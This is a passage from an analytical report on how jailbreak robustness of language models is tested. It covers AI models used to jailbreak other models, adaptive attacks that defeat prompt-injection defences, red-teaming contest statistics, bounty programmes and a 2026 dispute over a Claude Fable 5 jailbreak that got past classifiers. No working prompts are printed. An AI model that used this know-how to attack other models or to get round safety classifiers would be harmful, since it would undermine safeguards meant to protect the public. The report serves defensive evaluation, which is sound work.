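| **DeepSeek-V3** | 90% | 43% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 71% | 7% |
| **GPT-4o** | 61% | 2% |
| **o4-mini** | 34% | 0.02% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 33% | 0.01% |
| **Claude 4 Sonnet** | 3% | Practically zero |

When Hagendorff and colleagues put the same requests to the target models directly, as a casual user might, DeepSeek-V3 gave fully harmful answers more often than any other target, but to only about 4% of requests. AI attackers raised its rate to 90%. They got fully harmful answers from Claude 4 Sonnet to only two of the 70 requests.

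Success also depended on the attacking model. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests against at least one target, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes detected that it had succeeded and stopped on ethical grounds. Developers could therefore make such attacks harder by training models to refuse to jailbreak others, as Hagendorff and colleagues recommend. An attacker could respond by using an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

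The grades are less certain than they look, because the three AI graders agreed only moderately and an AI grader may give top marks to instructions that a specialist would recognise as wrong. These models are also old now, and the experiment doesn't show how the attackers would do against a 2026 model with strong classifiers and account bans.

More recent results show that a small model can become a capable attacker. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 26% to 61% on four selected requests to the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On four requests to gemma-4-31b, another open-weight model, the average rates ranged from under 1% to 50%. Neither target was a commercial service with its own classifiers and monitoring.

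### What this does to the lowest attacker level

The four-level scale assumes that a casual user can do little more than reword his request. Suppose a website lets him type in a question and then uses an AI jailbreaker to get the answer from Heron. His time, money and skill still make him a casual user, but he now has the kind of help that only experts have on the scale. A claim about casual users should therefore specify whether they can use such tools.

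Someone still has to set the tool up. Hagendorff and colleagues think their method requires no technical expertise, but it does require access to two models and a way to connect them. An office worker who gives up after three refusals probably won't arrange that, though a persistent amateur might do it in an afternoon. If the amateur had FAR.AI's toolkit, his maximum budget of $30,000 would pay for about 100 universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278 each.

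The better an AI jailbreaker works, the less an attacker's own jailbreaking skill matters. Domain skill matters as much as before, because getting an answer from the AI doesn't make the attacker able to judge it. The lowest level may need little change for models that resist AI attackers as well as Claude 4 Sonnet did in 2025, but a claim that assumes users will only reword their requests has little value for models like DeepSeek-V3.

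### How quickly developers can respond

A shared jailbreak works only until the developer blocks it. If 50 new people a day use the expert's jailbreak and Heron's developer blocks it after two days, 100 people will have used it, and her 100 hours of work average one hour per person. If the fix takes 20 days, 1,000 people will have used it, and the average falls to six minutes.

Fast fixes hurt sellers most. At $100 an hour, the expert has to recover $10,000 for her time, so she would have to charge 1,000 buyers $10 each or 100 buyers $100 each. Few buyers may pay $100 for a jailbreak they expect to fail within two days. People who post jailbreaks for fame don't have to recover any money, so fast fixes discourage them less.

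Early research was encouraging. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers should watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly, instead of trying to build a model that nobody can break. They tested five methods against six kinds of attack. The best used a language model to write many variations on an observed jailbreak and trained a classifier to recognise them.

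After seeing one example of each kind of attack, this defence cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks like the examples and more than 15-fold for altered versions. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Much of the reduction in successful attacks came from the variations, since the average success rate across both sets of attacks was 12% without them and about 1.3% with them.

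The experiment used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and began after someone had noticed the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues point out that the approach may be inadequate when a single answer can do great harm. In the example above, if the fix takes two days, 100 people still have whatever they got before it. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the defence works might design jailbreaks to avoid it.

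Later evidence shows that developers do block known jailbreaks, though not always quickly. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* counts how many jailbreaks from the firm's catalogue worked on successive Anthropic models. The number fell from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Fable 5's suspension cut the testing short. 0DIN also promotes its own tool for such tests. The counts suggest that someone who collects old jailbreaks will find fewer that work on each new model, though the 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 still left an attacker many to choose from.

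OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards for that launch as "our most robust yet". But according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks before release that worked throughout long hacking tasks and apparently didn't make the model any worse at them. If an expert had sold one instead of reporting it, buyers would have had nearly the model's full ability until OpenAI found and blocked the jailbreak.

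How quickly developers can make such fixes is disputed. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They add that developers set their own timetables for updates and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after about two weeks with a new classifier for the technique Amazon had reported, but the government's suspension makes this a poor guide to Anthropic's usual speed.

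### Why wide sharing is risky for attackers

The more people use a jailbreak, the more chances the developer has to notice it. Suppose each user has a 0.5% chance of drawing the developer's attention to it. The developer then has about a 2.5% chance of finding out if five people use the jailbreak, and an over 99% chance if 1,000 people do. Nearly identical requests from many accounts should also be easier to spot than one person's new technique.

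So the six-minute figure applies to a jailbreak that probably won't last long. A jailbreak kept secret among five people takes 20 hours of work per person on average and may last for months. That much work deters casual users but not a determined group, and a developer that watches only for widely copied jailbreaks could miss the secret one.

Once the developer knows about a jailbreak, it can search its stored conversations for earlier uses, ban those accounts and report serious cases to the police. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts shows that a developer can reconstruct what many of its users did. Tracing is harder if the attacker used stolen keys, as the hacktivist who attacked European political parties did. A developer also can't search conversations it has deleted or take back answers that people have saved.

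### Bounties and private reports

Many people who find jailbreaks tell the developer before anyone else. Amazon's researchers reported theirs to Anthropic, and AISI reported its own to OpenAI. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid response works best when most finders mean well and use methods similar to those of attackers. In that case, a developer learns about many jailbreaks before an attacker finds them, but only if the finders have somewhere to report them.

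OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise these programmes because researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company judges their work by criteria they can't see. Researchers need Anthropic's permission to disclose even jailbreaks that it has already fixed.

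Keeping a jailbreak secret makes sense while it still works, but permanent secrecy is harder to justify, especially if the jailbreak works on several companies' models, because the agreements don't clearly allow the finder to warn the other companies. The agreements may also deter some skilled people from taking part. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News objected that the agreement would silence participants and leave them with no recourse if OpenAI rejected their reports.

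Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, so a finder who wants money still has a reason to look for a buyer.

Other companies offer less. Where Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) have programmes for reporting security flaws, those programmes exclude jailbreaks. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found them unsuitable, because the buttons gave them no way to describe a jailbreak method and they got no acknowledgement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI redacted evidence that a universal jailbreak produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

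Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. They suggest that companies may ignore reports partly because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them. They want agreements that let finders warn governments and other affected companies immediately, and describe their work publicly after a fix or a set waiting period. They also propose an independent body that would receive reports, notify every affected developer and publish how long each one takes to fix its model.

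Software companies have had something similar since 1988 in CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the repair of security flaws. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, but developers do not have to take part.

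## Choosing automated and human tests to fit the attacker

A developer learns from bounties and private reports about the weaknesses that outsiders happened to find. To support a claim about particular attackers, it also has to run tests that imitate them. Suppose Heron's maker sends Heron 500 harmful requests overnight, gets 500 refusals and announces that Heron resists determined experts. An expert would have changed her approach after the first refusal, so the test provides almost no evidence that Heron could resist her.

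No standard prevents a company from making this mistake. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, compare them between models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

### What each test imitates

In the simplest test, testers put the same prewritten set of harmful prompts to every model. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 such prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime. For each prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions, which AI graders answer to judge how much a reply would help an attacker. Each prompt also has a harmless twin, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risk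 and 22 for refusing harmless requests, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 for risk and almost zero for refusals. Those models are long out of date, but developers can still use the method.

The prompts in a fixed set determine which attacker it imitates. Plain harmful questions imitate a casual user. The *FORTRESS* prompts are jailbreaks that experienced red-teamers wrote in spring 2025, so they are closer to what a persistent amateur might copy from someone more skilled. Each is a single message, so the test doesn't cover the office worker who rewords his request after a refusal. The set also leaves out hacking, partly because Knight and colleagues found it hard to grade automatically.

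In an automated search, software tries many combinations of known techniques, as in FAR.AI's random search. This resembles an attack by a persistent amateur who has good tools but no new ideas. In an adaptive automated attack, the software also uses each response to improve the next attempt, as a skilled person would.

Open competitions offer prizes to anyone who can break a model, so they attract hobbyists and a few unusually talented people. Developers can also pay experts directly, including some with domain skill. The most demanding test is a long engagement in which experts get inside knowledge, such as a description of the classifiers or access to the model without safeguards. Inside knowledge partly makes up for testers having less time than a state-backed team, which could spend a year working out what Heron's maker can explain to its testers in an afternoon.

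| Attacker level | Tests that imitate it | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Casual user** | Fixed sets of plain harmful requests, each followed by a few rewordings | People who stop after a few refusals won't get useful answers to requests like those in the set |
| **Persistent amateur** | Automated search through public jailbreaks; open competitions that admit beginners | A person who copies what was public on the test date will probably fail within the number of attempts tested |
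| **Determined expert** | Adaptive automated attacks; open competitions with large prizes; paid experts, some with domain skill | Experts like those tested will probably fail within the hours those experts spent |
| **State-backed team** | Long engagements in which paid experts with domain skill have inside knowledge | One strong team failed in the time it had, which is too little to support a claim about states |

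A developer that claims robustness to one level of attacker also needs the tests for the weaker levels, because an expert can use public jailbreaks too. An expert has good reason to try those before spending a week inventing a new one.

### When a weaker test gives the wrong answer

The best early evidence that the choice of test matters is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models. The paper compared experienced human red-teamers with six automated attacks against four defences, all applied to a small Llama 3 model. The attackers tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request and could hold a conversation with the model. Up to three people could try the same request, without seeing one another's work.

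On three of the defences, the humans' success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, Gray Swan's Cygnet, the humans succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported that automated attacks never succeeded. Those two figures come from different set-ups, so the exact difference between them means little. Successful human attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average. Even a casual user could spare that much time, but they wouldn't have the testers' experience.

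The automated tests also ranked the defences wrongly. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than a defence called RR, but humans broke Cygnet more often. A developer relying on the automated results would have chosen the defence that people found easier to break.

However, the human and automated attacks were run under different conditions. The automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, while about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one. Li and colleagues also ran the automated attacks with their default settings, without adapting them to each defence. For reasons like these, they advise caution in comparing the two success rates.

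Li and colleagues' second experiment is some of the best evidence for hiring people with domain skill. Attackers had to recover dangerous biological knowledge that researchers had tried to remove from a model. Most of the red-teamers knew no biology beyond school, and the group made little progress in half an hour, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work in total. The humans still beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points, but they succeeded less often than in the first experiment. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need some training in biology to do better, though they didn't test this with biologists.

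A year later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations showed that attack software can also do much better when someone adapts it to its target. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), they attacked 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

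| Target | Weaker test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| **Cygnet** (Li and colleagues, 2024) | Automated attacks, from the developers' own paper: 0% | Humans in conversation: 70.4% |
| **Spotlighting**, a defence against prompt injection (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) | Fixed attacks: as low as 1% | Adaptive search: over 95% |
| **Prompt Sandwiching**, another such defence (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) | Fixed attacks: as low as 1% | Adaptive search: over 95% |

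Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 people, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Without the number of attempts, these counts don't show whether the people or the software succeeded more often. But in every scenario, people succeeded where the fixed attacks had failed.

Together, the two studies suggest that software did badly in 2024 largely because nobody had adapted it, and less because it lacked human ingenuity. If so, a developer that couldn't afford human testers still has no excuse for a weak automated test, because it could have set the software to revise its attacks.

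The later study doesn't show how strong an attacker has to be to break a defence, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and would count it as broken even if the attack took a cluster of computers 24 hours. No casual user would go to that trouble, so a defence could fail their test and still justify a claim of robustness to casual users. They also tested each defence by itself, whereas a company such as OpenAI combines several and bans accounts.

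### Newer models, and a government test

Testing a model only with single messages is still misleading in 2026. Cisco's *proprietary problems* tests 15 closed models and compares attacks that use one message with attacks that use a whole conversation. Continuing the conversation raised the attackers' success rate from 2.74% to 24.68% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

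Conversation didn't always help the attacker. Against Amazon's Nova Lite, the success rate was almost 35 percentage points lower in conversations than with single messages, so a developer can't assume from conversation tests alone that single messages are safer. When Cisco switched on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, success in conversations fell by about 45 points, so results from testing a model with reasoning on don't apply if the developer sells it with reasoning off. Cisco sells AI security products, which gives it a reason to publicise weaknesses, but that wouldn't explain why conversation sometimes helped attackers and sometimes hindered them.

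These figures compare two styles of attack, not humans against software. FAR.AI's comparison of random and expert-guided searches is closer to that, and the expert-guided search did better only on the two weaker models.

A recent government test shows what people can do with known techniques. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, tried to get plans for violent attacks from the consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, all four models refused at first, but the investigators got past each model's refusals in under 12 hours.

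Twelve hours is well within the four weeks that the scale above allows a persistent amateur. The investigators weren't ordinary amateurs, because the GAO's own experts helped them choose what to ask for. They also tested models from the spring of 2026. Still, a developer whose automated tests had shown near-perfect refusals would have to explain how a few people with known techniques did so much better than the tests did.

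### Most red-teamers never broke anything

Open competitions produce much larger numbers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported these totals in December 2026:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Red-teamers** | 4,508 |
| **Red-teamers with at least one break** | 1,179 |
| **Attempts** (messages from red-teamers) | 5.7 million |
| **Breaks** | 157,308 |
| **Breaks per attempt** | 2.8% |

The totals appear under Hazard Hunt November '26, a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November. They probably describe that contest, though they cover 26 models and the contest's own entry lists 24.

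A rate of 2.8% makes the models sound about equally hard for everyone. The 4,508 red-teamers sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If every message had a separate 2.8% chance of success, the chance that a person who sent 1,260 of them never succeeded would be:

> (1 − 0.028)¹²⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000000003

So practically everyone should have had a break, but only 26% did. The people who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each.

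Differences between the models can't explain this. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. Even someone who sent all 1,260 messages to GPT-6.1 Terra would have had a 98% chance of breaking it at least once.

Skill is the obvious explanation. If everyone had sent the same number of messages, about 10.6% of the messages from the successful quarter would have succeeded, and none of the messages from everyone else. The 2.8% figure would then be an average across the two groups, and no one in the contest would have had that chance of success.

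Unequal effort could also explain a lot. If each message has a 2.8% chance of a break, a person who sends ten messages and leaves has only a 25% chance of at least one break. If most entrants did that and a few sent tens of thousands of messages, about a quarter of entrants would have a break even if all were equally skilled. Gray Swan's totals are not enough to separate the two explanations. A table of breaks by the number of messages each person sent could be enough, and it would be more useful than the average for claims about a particular attacker level.

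The word "attempt" also needs care, because here it means a single message. An attack that takes a conversation of ten messages counts as ten attempts, so its success rate looks a tenth as high as it would if the conversation counted once. Averages from earlier contests present the same difficulty. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million prompt injection attacks on 22 models, of which about 3% succeeded. NIST, the American standards agency, helped to analyse another contest, in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. Most attempts in such a contest can fail even when every model is hijacked at least once, as all 13 were in that one.

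For chemical and biological weapons, Gray Swan publishes separate benchmarks that cover 54 models. They measure how often a jailbreak attack gets through in one attempt. The rates for ten attempts in this table are calculations, which assume that each attempt has the same separate chance:

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, ten attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, ten attempts |
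|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 1.4% | 13% | 2.9% | 25% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | 2.3% | 21% | 3.3% | 29% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | 5.7% | 44% | 6.2% | 47% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true rates for ten attempts could be lower or higher. iAfrica reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure but gives no figures. A developer making a claim about persistent amateurs needs measured rates for many attempts, because these attackers won't stop after one, as a casual user may.

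### What "no break found" proves

Sometimes nobody breaks the model. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts on Heron and all of them fail. By the rule of three, Heron's maker can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That sounds safe, but an attacker who makes 2,000 attempts at that rate has a good chance of at least one success:

> 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The rate could be far below 0.1%, or even zero, but the test can't rule out a rate high enough that a patient attacker would usually succeed.

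The same reasoning shows how large a test has to be. Suppose Heron's maker wants to be 95% confident that an attacker who makes *n* attempts has at most a 10% chance of success. The rate per attempt must then be below about 0.105/*n*. Since *N* failures in a row show only that the rate is below about 3/*N*, the maker needs:

> *N* = (3 / 0.105) × *n* ≈ 28*n*

Testers therefore need about 28 failed attempts for every attempt the attacker will make. For an attacker who makes 2,000 attempts, they need about 57,000 failures. These would cost about $2,850 with software at 5 cents per attempt, or about $285,000 with people who make 20 attempts an hour and earn $100 an hour.

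The bound from the automated test applies only to attacks like those in the sample, which is a serious limitation. If the software draws from a fixed list of techniques, the woman who broke Heron in twelve days could try one that isn't on the list.

The attempts also have to be independent, and human attempts rarely are. If 30 testers each try 100 variations of their own idea, the 3,000 failures are closer to 30 independent trials. The upper bound on the success rate of a new idea is then about 10%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent attempts.

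One way around this problem is to count people instead of attempts. Sharma and colleagues described Anthropic's 2025 test of its prototype classifiers, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak and none got answers to all ten questions. If those people were a random sample of skilled red-teamers, Anthropic could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.6% (3/183) of such red-teamers would succeed with the same effort.

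Anthropic's later public contest illustrates the 1.6% figure. Four of its 339 entrants, or 1.2%, got answers to all eight questions. The contest used different questions and a different version of the safeguards, so it wasn't a repeat of the first test. But if each participant in the first test had also had a 1.2% chance of success, a group of 183 would still have had no successes about 11% of the time. So equally strong safeguards could have produced no breaks in the first test and four in the contest.

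A success rate of 1.2% per person isn't reassuring if many people try. Among 100 attackers like those entrants, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%, and whoever succeeds could share the jailbreak with the others.

The time each participant spent also limits what a test can show. In the first test, 183 people spent 3,000 hours in total, an average of about 16 hours, or two working days, each. A determined expert on the scale above has several months. Some participants presumably spent much longer than 16 hours, and their failures are better evidence about a determined expert than the failures of people who tried for an evening. Along with the total hours, a developer should report how many testers spent more than 40, 100 and 200 hours.

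Finally, volunteers may differ from attackers in ways that nobody can measure. A contest attracts people willing to show the developer their best technique for money or fame. A spy, or a criminal who makes a living from a secret jailbreak, has strong reason to stay away.

### Cheap software and scarce people

Automated tests have a large practical advantage because Heron's maker can repeat them after every weekly update. It can't ask the same 183 people to return every week. Even if they agreed, they would remember what they had learned the week before, so a rise in their success rate might not mean that Heron had become weaker.

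Automated attacks are also improving, as Hagendorff and colleagues' tests of AI jailbreakers show. But Nasr and colleagues say that human red-teamers are the most effective source of attacks made for a particular defence, and that experts still routinely succeed where existing automated attacks fail. Their own software did extremely well, but people had to choose which kind of attack suited each defence and tune it, so much of what looks like automation depends on expert judgement.

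Nasr and colleagues also found that the automated attacks that worked best on image-recognition systems are unreliable on language models. These attacks use the target's internal calculations to find the most effective change to an input, but a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on a language model. The researchers recommend attacks that work directly with text. These are also more realistic for testing a closed model such as Heron, because an outside attacker can't see its internal calculations.

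Human testing is slow, though. Knight and colleagues note that people may spend hours finding a single weakness, while companies keep releasing new models and updating old ones. The number of suitable testers is also limited. In an interview for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models.

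In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, entrants could break some Chinese open-weight models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever red-teamers could usually break them within about a day. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Contests have since moved to AI agents, and setting up an attack on one takes more technical knowledge than persuading a chatbot. Gray Swan's community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson told Kahn that it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people interested.

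The shortage of testers might be partly good news because attackers need the same skills, though the new difficulty is mostly in setting up attacks on agents. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon doesn't need to hide instructions on a web page. Fredrikson also thinks an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience. If he is right, a determined amateur could become an expert faster than people making claims about robustness to amateurs might assume.

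The lawyer's case is a reason to hold large open contests. A developer recruiting experts by their qualifications would not have looked for him. Suppose one person in 500 has a talent like his. A company that invites 200 people at random has a 67% chance of missing everyone with that talent (0.998²⁰⁰). A contest with 4,508 entrants would include about nine of them on average. Paying that many people by the hour would be far too expensive, but a contest pays only for results.

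Open contests suit some harms better than others. A developer may not want thousands of strangers trying to extract real instructions for a biological weapon, because one of them might succeed. Gray Swan also runs private contests with vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements. According to Kahn, some of these contests use models without their safeguards. Testers can compare such a model's answers with those a jailbreak unlocks, and so tell whether the jailbreak has made the answers worse. However, private groups are smaller and less varied, so they are less likely to include someone like the lawyer from Melbourne.

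Automated and human tests are most useful together. Gray Swan uses attacks from its public contests in its benchmarks, so that an attack one person invents can be tested on dozens of models. It also keeps the benchmark items private, because a developer that trained a model on them could get a good score without making the model safer against new attacks. Even a private benchmark goes out of date as people invent new techniques, so someone has to keep adding to it.

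The order of the tests affects the cost. Suppose an automated search costs $500 and finds three weaknesses, and an expert who charges $100 an hour would have needed an eight-hour day to find each one. If Heron's developer runs the search first and fixes what it finds, it saves $2,400 of the expert's time. She can then spend those three days on weaknesses that the software can't find. If she finds one, the developer can have the software try variations of it on every later version of Heron.

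How much to spend on automated and human tests depends on the claim. For a claim about casual users, Heron's maker could spend almost everything on software and pay a few people to check the graders and hold ordinary conversations with Heron. For a claim about persistent amateurs, it would also have to pay someone to collect new public jailbreaks every week. For a claim about determined experts, most of the money should go to people, including biologists or hackers who know what an attacker would need. A developer that can't afford those people can still test its model cheaply and well, but it should leave experts out of its claim.

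## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and the scales for rating jailbreaks

Even a developer that has tested its model well can face a dispute over what a new jailbreak proves. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government responded to a reported jailbreak by restricting the model, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since each published a scale for measuring this.

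### Three days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic described Fable 5's capabilities as similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. Preventing misuse of Fable 5 therefore depended heavily on its safeguards. Anthropic says that its staff, the US government, AISI and private testers attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

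Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next, relying largely on unnamed sources. On Thursday evening, Amazon called officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat".

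Anthropic received the letter imposing export controls at 5:21 p.m. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

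### What each side was judging

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. Several less capable models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was minor. It added that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since every safeguard in the industry has the same weakness.

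According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific reasons, but officials gave reasons to the press. One told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration first. The day after the suspension, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said on X that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, Tom's Hardware reported. Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

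Anthropic was judging what Amazon's researchers had got out of the model, while the official seemed more worried about what a better jailbreak might get out of it. The fact that Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit would do little to reassure the official, because no jailbreak could give Haiku 4.5 the abilities of Mythos. That worry would also explain why the controls covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past.

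The official's standard would halt only releases of models as capable as Mythos. But if any jailbreak justifies withdrawing such a model, and Anthropic is right that every model can be jailbroken, then no company could keep a model that capable on the market.

Anthropic's comparison is also incomplete, because it showed only that weaker models could match what was in Amazon's report, not everything the technique might get from Fable 5. Willison (2026), a software developer, cites the security specialist Katie Moussouris as saying that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Using such flaws lets researchers check the answers, but it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would find flaws that nobody knows about.

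Suppose the report had contained ten flaws and weaker models had found all ten. Even if those ten were a random sample of the flaws the technique can uncover, Anthropic could be 95% confident only that weaker models would miss fewer than 26% of all such flaws (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

Independent commentators mostly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Willison agreed. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called the jailbreak minor "at most", but admitted knowing very little about the specifics. Moussouris was the best informed of the three because she had read the report, though Anthropic had shown it to her.

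An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. This suggests that the government approached Amazon, whereas Axios's sources say Amazon contacted the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose from the suspension. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, which appears to be a post Amazon published after Fable 5's return, says the most important aim of such safeguards is to keep "deep vulnerability research" from adversaries. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's researchers hadn't obtained research of that kind from Fable 5.

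When Fortune (2026) covered the dispute on 15 June, it was still unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it had first contacted Anthropic. The date of first contact affects how seriously to take Sacks's accusation, because Anthropic's refusal to act would look much worse if it had known about the report for days than if it had had 90 minutes and no details. Axios also didn't report what the other five companies had told officials.

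### The safety margin and the cost of the fix

When Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that he had only coaxed the model past its refusals, and that separate classifiers still guarded against the most dangerous uses, as SecurityWeek reported. Amazon's technique did get past the classifiers, but Anthropic argued that it had reached only the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

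Anthropic explained in July how its classifiers are supposed to treat four kinds of cyber request:

| Kind of request | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| **High-risk dual use** | Breaking into systems, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
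| **Low-risk dual use** | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| **Benign** | Debugging, installing patches, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from some mistaken blocks |

A wide margin can make a jailbreak harmless even though it works. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (clearly safe) to 1 (clearly dangerous), and real harm starts at 0.6. A developer with a narrow margin blocks everything above 0.5, and one with a wide margin blocks everything above 0.3. Then someone finds a jailbreak that makes any request look 0.2 safer than it is. Under the narrow margin, requests up to 0.7 now get through, and some of them are harmful. Under the wide margin, only requests up to 0.5 get through, and none are harmful. The disadvantage is that the wide margin also blocks honest users whose requests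 score between 0.3 and 0.5, whether or not anyone has found a jailbreak.

Anthropic's explanation fits most of what Amazon found, since other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The exploit is harder to classify, because Anthropic's own July list includes developing exploits among the high-risk uses. By that list, Amazon's researchers may have got past the margin in that one case. Anthropic could reply that an exploit any model can write isn't high-risk. But it published the detailed list only after the dispute, so outsiders had little chance to check in June where the margin ended.

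To fix the problem, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says the model may still give some information in the remaining cases, but not enough to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless requests the classifier flags. If programmers sent the model five million requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one more in every 500, it would wrongly flag another 10,000 a day.

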